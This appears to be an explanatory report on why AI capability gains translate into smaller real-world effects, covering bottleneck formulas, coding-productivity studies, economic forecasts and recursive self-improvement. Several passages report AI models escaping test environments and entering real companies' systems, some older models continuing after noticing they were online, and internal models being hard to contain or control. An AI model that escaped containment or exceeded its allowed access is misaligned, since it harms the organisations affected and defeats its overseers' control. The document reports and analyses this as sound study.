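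Grace explains this as a trade between resources. Flexible intelligence is useful for a new or rare problem because people already have some to spare. When a problem keeps coming up, it can be worth paying once for an inflexible tool that solves just that problem. The tool replaces thought with whatever is cheap at the time, such as metal or heat.

Offices can make the same trade. An agent can read thousands of invoices in different layouts and type the amounts into a spreadsheet. But if suppliers agree to send the figures in one standard format, a simple program can copy them across without an agent. Agents might speed up this change, because they can write the simple programs. An agent could spend an hour on a script that runs every night for ten years without any AI. The script's impact might be considerable, but a measure of AI use would miss nearly all of it.

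Inflexible tools work only while conditions stay predictable. The rabbit mould can't make a chocolate hen, and the invoice script fails if a supplier changes the format. This limits them to frequent, regular tasks, but those tasks fill a large part of many working days. The industrial revolution depended heavily on machines that did one thing, such as spinning thread, without understanding it.

### Harm from limited systems

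A system can also do serious harm while lacking most human abilities. In a joint statement published on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed.

An AI could have far-reaching effects without being superintelligent, for example by breaking a widely used encryption method. Much of cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. If an AI found a shortcut for one of them, every bank, government and messaging service that relies on that problem might become vulnerable at once. Finding the shortcut would take great skill in mathematics and computing, but not judgement about business or politics,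 or any of the other abilities that today's models would need to qualify as superintelligent.

The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. They haven't named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. But they have moved up their own switch to the post-quantum standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

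US officials had already issued warnings on December 2 that were hard to reconcile. In one notice, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be right if an attack would be difficult or would affect only certain systems, but outsiders can't judge this without knowing which algorithms are involved.

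By the afternoon of December 5, bitcoin was trading near $43,200, more than 25% below its December 1 close. Bitcoin depends on cryptography to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, but the companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect it, and other news may have contributed to the fall. Still, the discoveries have led two large companies to rush a difficult migration and have probably unsettled a market, even though the models that made the discoveries are unreleased and no attack has been made public.

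A system can also cause harm while only trying to complete its assigned task. Several companies reported in 2026 that their models had escaped test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), and in some cases the models entered real companies' systems. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests had left them connected, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Some older models continued after finding evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest model involved stopped.

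These incidents happened because AI systems that were skilled at breaking into computers held false beliefs about their surroundings while doing routine tasks. Better judgement would have made the incidents less likely. A jagged profile can therefore be dangerous in itself, when a system is capable enough to do harm but not to recognise that it should stop.

Drexler warned of other dangers that don't require a superintelligent agent. AI services could strengthen people who mean harm and help companies make seductive and addictive products.

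### Capable systems that stay inside

The nearest real cases to a sealed superintelligence are the models that AI companies keep for themselves. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Even these models don't yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so they don't fill the empty box in the table.

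Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that puts it at a disadvantage.

Unreleased models can still affect people who can't use them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's October results in mathematics and the cryptographic weaknesses all came from such models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another, which Anthropic used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but didn't plan to release. Code and data made inside the company can end up in products that millions of people use. A system would have almost no impact only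 if its owners kept both the model and its results to themselves and didn't act on those results.

A company can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities, which makes the public product less capable than the model itself. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly while initially limiting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

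Laws can also limit the impact of a capable AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) mentions bans on legal advice from AI, which keep it out of this work however good its advice is. Governments can also restrict a whole model. *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (Axios, 2026) reported that by June 2026 investors and executives were complaining about ad hoc government decisions on access to the most advanced models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said it was hard to build a business around "a moving target". This uncertainty can reduce a model's impact even without a ban, because firms hesitate to depend on something they might lose.

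Cost is probably the least permanent barrier. If a superintelligence cost $1 billion per answer and that price fell fourfold a year, an answer would cost under $1,000 within a decade. At the original price, nobody would use it to check a lease, so it would have little effect on ordinary work. But a government might still pay for a vaccine design during a pandemic, and that one answer could save millions of lives. High costs therefore limit how broadly a system changes the world more than how deeply it can change one part.

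### Would a superintelligence overcome these barriers?

Some people would object that nobody could stop a real superintelligence from changing the world. It would be far better than people at persuasion, law, engineering and computer security, so it might talk its owners into releasing it, defeat a ban in court or find a way to run on cheaper chips. Kapoor and colleagues, who reject this view, describe it as the belief that superintelligence will transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks". They say many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics hold it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

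The 2026 test incidents give the objection some support. Models well short of superintelligence accessed systems that nobody intended them to, although in Anthropic's tests a human mistake had made this possible.

But Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, and the objection also depends on claims about goals and power. A system overcomes a ban only if it is trying to do something that the ban prevents. A superintelligence might have no aim beyond answering each question well. Drexler argues that high intelligence doesn't imply a drive to reshape the world, and that even a very capable system can have a bounded task.

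Power also depends on more than intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), a podcaster, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks all three are clever, but not what people have in mind when they imagine superintelligence. Presidents can achieve many goals because other people carry out their orders.

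Legg and Hutter's formal measure avoids part of this problem because it compares agents in the same environments. Command of an army is part of the environment, so a fair comparison would give it to every agent or to none. A high score would then mean that a system makes unusually good use of whatever position it has. Its effect on the world would still depend on that position, such as whether it had a head of state's powers or was confined to a locked room.

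A superintelligence could be isolated from the outside world, but it might not stay that way for long. Companies already build agents that pursue goals over many steps, and they connect them to email, code and customer accounts because connected agents are more useful. The owner of a superintelligence would have the same incentive to connect it, with much more money at stake.

Even with goals, tools and willing owners, a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", as Genewein and colleagues put it. Overcoming some barriers also requires other people's consent. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Better computer simulations might replace part of a trial, but regulators would first have to accept them as evidence.

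## Why do large gains in capability produce smaller gains in output?

Regulators and clinical trials could slow down even a superintelligence, and more ordinary obstacles slow down today's agents. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to fix a bug in an invoicing program, and a programmer would have needed five hours. The agent is thirty times faster on that task, but very little of that gain may reach the national economy, because part of it can be lost at each step in between.

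The programmer's *job* also includes talking to customers, attending meetings and checking what the agent did, and none of that has become thirty times faster. Within the *firm*, a colleague has to review the change and other teams have to adapt to it. If the firm releases a new version once a month, a bug fixed on the third reaches customers on the same day as one fixed on the fourth. Across the *industry*, customers may not want more invoicing software, so vendors that all improve their products at once may mostly take business from each other. Many firms haven't adopted the new tools, and some need a regulator's approval before they change their systems. Software makes up only about 2% of the US economy, so even a large improvement in it would barely raise *national output* unless better software also made other work more productive.

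### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck is a step that doesn't get faster and so limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose a software team takes ten days to deliver a new feature. Writing the code takes three days, and deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it take the other seven. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 0.3 days and the feature takes 7.3. The team now works 10/7.3 = 1.37 times as fast.

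More generally, let the whole job take one unit of time, and let s be the share of it that becomes k times faster. The other steps still take 1 − s, and the faster ones take s/k, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.3 and k = 10, this gives a speed-up of 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37. If coding took no time, k would be infinite, but the speed-up would still be only 1/0.7 = 1.43. Once k is large, increasing s helps far more than increasing k further. A team that used agents to speed up nine tenths of its work tenfold would be 5.3 times as fast. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

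These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data. The formula assumes that the slow steps take the same time as before, but reviewing takes longer when there is more code to read. It also assumes that people move to the remaining work. Suppose three of the team's ten members only write code, and the other seven are already fully occupied with everything else. When coding becomes ten times faster, finished code accumulates faster than the seven can handle it, and the team releases no more features than before. The team gets the full gain only if most of the coders take on other work.

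### Evidence from software developers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The official measure was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of coding tools, including Claude Code, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

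The company reached its target only in the tenth month. By then, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to allow for other trends. Their main estimate is that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

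Reviewing soon became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers came to cover about 84%. The company had in effect sped up review too, partly by automating it and partly by doing less of it. The share of changes that developers had to reverse didn't rise, which is reassuring, but this is a coarse measure of quality. It doesn't measure, for example, whether anyone at the company understands the code well enough to change it next year.

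Other organisations are also reviewing less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had per thousand lines in early 2024. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the figure was 46%, so the decline isn't limited to code that people know came from an agent.

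After a change is merged, more work remains before it reaches people in a product they use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains beyond merging, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

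| Measure of output | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of output, because a tool can easily write more than a problem needs. But the gain also shrinks from 180% for commits to 30% for releases, the packaged versions that developers issue to users. The figure for pull requests roughly matches the doubling at He and colleagues' company. So that company's releases or sales may have grown much less than its official measure, though He and colleagues didn't study either.

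Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of these apps are poor or people need more time to discover good ones. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, such as a script that saves an accounts department a day every month.

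### Adoption, profits and hiring

Most businesses haven't gone nearly as far as the company with the doubling target. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown.

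The price of the tools probably isn't the main reason. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Even after this roughly 20-fold increase, it was only around $19 per pull request, well below the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. The return on this spending depends on what the extra changes are worth to customers. If competing firms all have the same tools, they may have to pass the savings on as lower prices. Flat profits could therefore mean that AI isn't achieving much, or that customers are getting most of the benefit.

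A firm can also use a productivity gain to hire fewer people instead of producing more. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for signs of this in the payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11% in the exposed group and grown by about 10% in the other (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

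It isn't clear how much of the employment gap for young workers is due to AI. In a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, part of the trend began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their payroll data.

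Studies elsewhere have mixed results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on youth hiring in the US and the UK. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no clear fall in total employment. According to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown in hiring could explain the Canadian pattern without AI.

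### What the national figures show

US output per hour of work has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s, according to the economist Chad Syverson (Economic Innovation Group, 2026). If the faster growth continued for ten years, output per person would be about 7% higher than at the old rate. AI may be contributing now, but it probably didn't start the acceleration, which began when investment in AI was still small.

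Syverson also found that productivity tended to improve more in the sectors that use AI more, such as information and finance, but the relationship was weak enough to be a coincidence. The main exception is retail, where productivity rose sharply even though few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against ignoring a sector just because it doesn't fit.

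Official statistics can also understate the early benefits of a new technology. Suppose an insurer takes ten of its 100 clerks off claims for a year to redesign the department around agents. Measured output may fall by 10%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output, as they would a new office. In later years, the department handles more claims with the same staff, and the figures overstate the clerks' productivity because they don't include the redesign as an investment. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Syverson and two colleagues found that the period of understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies.

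Economists disagree about where the US is on this curve. In February, Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the country was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", but that confirming this would take several more periods of growth. The same month, the Congressional Budget Office added a productivity gain from AI to its forecasts for the first time. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* objects that the government is now counting on gains that may not arrive.

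### Adding up from tasks to the economy

Many economists forecast the effects of AI by starting from individual tasks and applying *Hulten's theorem*. Under this theorem, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by that part's share of spending. The same rule applies to losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of spending becomes 10% less productive, so total output falls by 2%.

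*AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, breaks the calculation for AI into four factors. They are the share of tasks that AI can do, weighted by wages; the fraction of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost; labour's share of all income; and the fraction of time that AI saves on each task. With round numbers chosen for illustration, the sum might be

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.009

Productivity would end up 0.9% higher once firms had made all these changes. That is the total gain, not a gain per year.

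The best-known low estimate uses this method. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise *total factor productivity*, the output from a given amount of labour and capital combined, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His evidence on time savings came from early AI tools, and today's agents can do much more. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel soon replied with different assumptions that gave about 0.7 percentage points a year, or roughly 7% over a decade. *AI Economics* found that a higher estimate from Anthropic used nearly the same scope and labour share as Acemoglu's, and that the entire difference came from the assumed gain per task.

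Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, but a more recent estimate applies it to a large one. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster professionals worked with successive AI models and projected the trend forward. It multiplied the 19.9% of tasks that AI could automate by a productivity boost of 175.1% and a labour share of 57% to get a gain of about 20% over ten years. But these tasks make up only 0.199 × 0.57 = 11.3% of all costs. With s = 0.113, the bottleneck formula gives a gain of at most 12.8%, even if the tasks took no time. The calculation also makes no allowance for tasks that aren't worth automating.

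Estimates of this kind can also be too low, because they cover only the tasks that people do now and leave out new products and scientific discoveries. This helps explain why forecasts differ so much. According to Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), they range from Acemoglu's total of 0.5% over a decade to Dario Amodei's 10–20% growth a year. At 10% a year, the economy would be 2.6 times as large after ten years.

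### Weak links and explosive growth

The effect of a large change on output depends on how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At σ = 0, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When σ is below 1, every task is a potential *weak link*, because a limited amount of it caps total output however much people produce of everything else.

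Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the gain from doing a set of tasks infinitely well:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is the tasks' share of total costs. When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the result equals the ceiling in the bottleneck formula. The table shows the formula's results for three sets of tasks.

| Tasks done infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
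|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, so unlimited AI labour for all cognitive work would raise output by only 19%. This result depends heavily on σ. Demirer and colleagues estimated a similar value, 0.25, for how well human effort and AI's output substitute for each other in software development, but this may not apply to the whole economy. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that the values in economy-wide models partly reflect how firms organise their work, so they might change if firms reorganised around AI. The formula also holds the rest of the economy fixed, but output would rise further if the office workers whom AI replaced moved into building, nursing or other work where labour was still scarce.

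History gives some support to the weak-link idea. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about the paper, points out that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. But none of those inventions could take over nearly every task, and the models predict a very different result for a technology that could.

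As long as some essential tasks need people, the number of people and their skill at those tasks limit output. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, that limit disappears. An economy can then invest its output in machines that produce still more output, and new ideas make every machine better. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. In some versions of the model, income becomes infinite on a particular date. This can't happen, since land and energy are limited, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being realistic.

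Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation in US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060. But if 3% of tasks always need people, growth never explodes and eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5% a year. In the slower future, growth looks the same with or without full automation for the next 75 years, so modest growth today doesn't rule out an explosion later.

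The simulations also rest on uncertain data. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how much work firms had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic".

Some critics accept the model but expect the weak links to disappear much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task needed for growth. It says the main disagreement is about robots, because the slower simulation implies that machines won't match people at general physical labour until the 2040s or later. If so, evidence about coding agents can't settle the disagreement, because an agent may write excellent software for a robot that still can't rewire an old house.

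Weak links don't limit harm in the same way. Jones notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. A hospital needs its doctors, electricity, drug supplies and patient records to treat anyone. An AI that improved only one of these would help a little, while an attacker who used AI to destroy the records might close the hospital.

### Can AI do the adopting?

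In many workplaces, the slow steps depend on how people have organised the work. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They reject the idea that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, but they also object to treating existing professions and rules as fixed. They think that anyone who identifies a bottleneck should then ask whether institutions can safely remove it.

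Electricity is the usual precedent. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quoted the economic historian Paul David, who called this change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

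People who expect faster change reply that an AI, unlike a motor, might be able to redesign the factory. An agent can study a company's records, connect its old programs, write the new procedures and explain them to the staff. New firms could also avoid having to reorganise by never hiring human employees. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) quotes an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks people underestimate the advantages of a company in which AIs do all the work. Such a company could copy its best worker, or its best manager, thousands of times. It could take customers from established firms instead of waiting for those firms to reorganise.

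The study by He and colleagues provides some evidence for each side. Automated reviewers overtook human ones within months of the company setting its target, so AI removed part of a bottleneck that AI had created. Developers' output rose by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, which fits the idea that new organisations will gain more than old ones. Yet even this company, with unlimited tools and a clear instruction from its leaders, needed ten months to double one measure of output in the kind of work that suits agents best.

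How much a gain in capability raises output probably depends on why people are still involved in each step. Some steps need a person because AI isn't good enough, as when a programmer corrects an agent's design, and better models could remove that kind of bottleneck quickly. Other steps need a person's consent, attention or legal responsibility, which a more capable model doesn't automatically supply. An all-AI accounting firm that offered flawless audits at a tenth of the usual price would have no staff to retrain or old procedures to replace, but clients would still have to trust it with their records and banks would have to accept its reports. If the law required a licensed person to sign each audit, the firm could complete only as many as its human signatories were willing to take responsibility for.

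## Could coding agents lead to superintelligence by automating AI research?

AI research has fewer institutional obstacles to automation than accounting does. A company that uses agents to build a better model is its own customer, so it doesn't have to win a client's trust and usually doesn't need a licensed professional to sign off on the work. The work also suits coding agents because it consists largely of writing code and running experiments. The best reason not to dismiss these agents as office tools is that a system far short of superintelligence might be able to build a superintelligent one.

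Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw its training examples in a different order. The researcher changes the training program, trains one small model with each order, and compares their scores. If the new order scores higher, the researcher tries it on larger models. Coding agents already do the kind of work that comes between the idea and the final decision, and the scores let them check the result quickly. If the idea succeeds, the next model will be better, and it may also be better at helping with the next experiment.

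People in the field call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where people still do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. RSI in this sense has begun, though that is a much weaker claim than claiming an intelligence explosion. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the industry's current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as Scientific American reported.

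### The steps from a coding agent to an explosion

To get from one to the other, five things have to be true, and any of them could fail even if the ones before it hold:

1. Agents can do most of the work of AI research. They may fail at the parts that are hard to check, such as choosing which question to pursue.
2. Doing this work faster makes AI itself progress much faster. It may not, if experiments have to wait for scarce computing power.
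3. Each improvement speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner. If new ideas get harder to find faster than agents get better at finding them, progress slows down even with no people involved.
4. This continues long enough to produce a very large gain. It could stop after a few rounds for lack of chips or electricity, or because the software has little room left to improve.
5. The gain extends to virtually all domains of interest. An AI that is superb at AI research might still be a mediocre negotiator.

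People often treat evidence for one step as evidence for the next. A company may truthfully report that AI writes nearly all its code, but as Narayanan observed, such companies release software only moderately faster than before.

### How much AI research do agents already do?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on their own research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

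A LessWrong discussion started by METR's Thomas Kwa considered what an eightfold rise in code could mean. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project still needs the same mix of work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other half of each project would take as long as before. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the mix has changed, and that engineers now write code they would once have skipped. One participant described this happening with product ideas, where the team could test more of them at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

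In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If that were 26% of working time and Claude did that work instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of at most 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with the work that people still lead.

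The same formula shows why the last part of the work matters. If agents did 90% of the work instantly, research could be up to 10 times as fast. At 99% it could be up to 100 times as fast, and with full automation human work would no longer limit the speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones, but they may be harder, because companies hand over the easiest tasks first.

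OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

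These numbers measure how much the agents run rather than how much they achieve. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

Agents do best when somebody else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a speedup of about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

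Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

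### Is AI progress itself speeding up?

The best independent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

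The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR said much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust much of the assessment without being able to check it, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on the missing evidence.

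If progress really has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this argument in two stages. First, AI improves both because companies train it with more computing power and because they find better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Second, finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

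speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the speed requires nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, rising to about 10 after accounting for the easier ideas that researchers have already used up.

This conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation requires algorithms to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to increase about 3.2 times. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits the higher figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and its own research showing that such surveys have trouble getting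 accurate answers.

Still, the evidence for some acceleration is stronger than it was in the summer. The unreleased models in METR's data make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue this from the public models alone.

### A model of the feedback loop

A faster pace is not yet an explosion. In an explosion each gain also has to bring the next one sooner, and a simple model shows when that happens. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be all the research anyone has done so far. Suppose that

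A = R^r

where r describes how well research pays off. Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A.

If r is 1, doubling A means doubling R. Each doubling takes twice as much new research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers, so it takes the same time. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much new research as the last. The workforce has still only doubled, so the doubling takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only 1.78 times as much research and 0.89 times as long. In general,

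time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
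| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Whenever r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about nine years if r is 1.2. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to literally happen, since something would stop the process first. Genewein and colleagues also expect physical limits to slow the growth into an S-curve, but say that nobody knows at what point.

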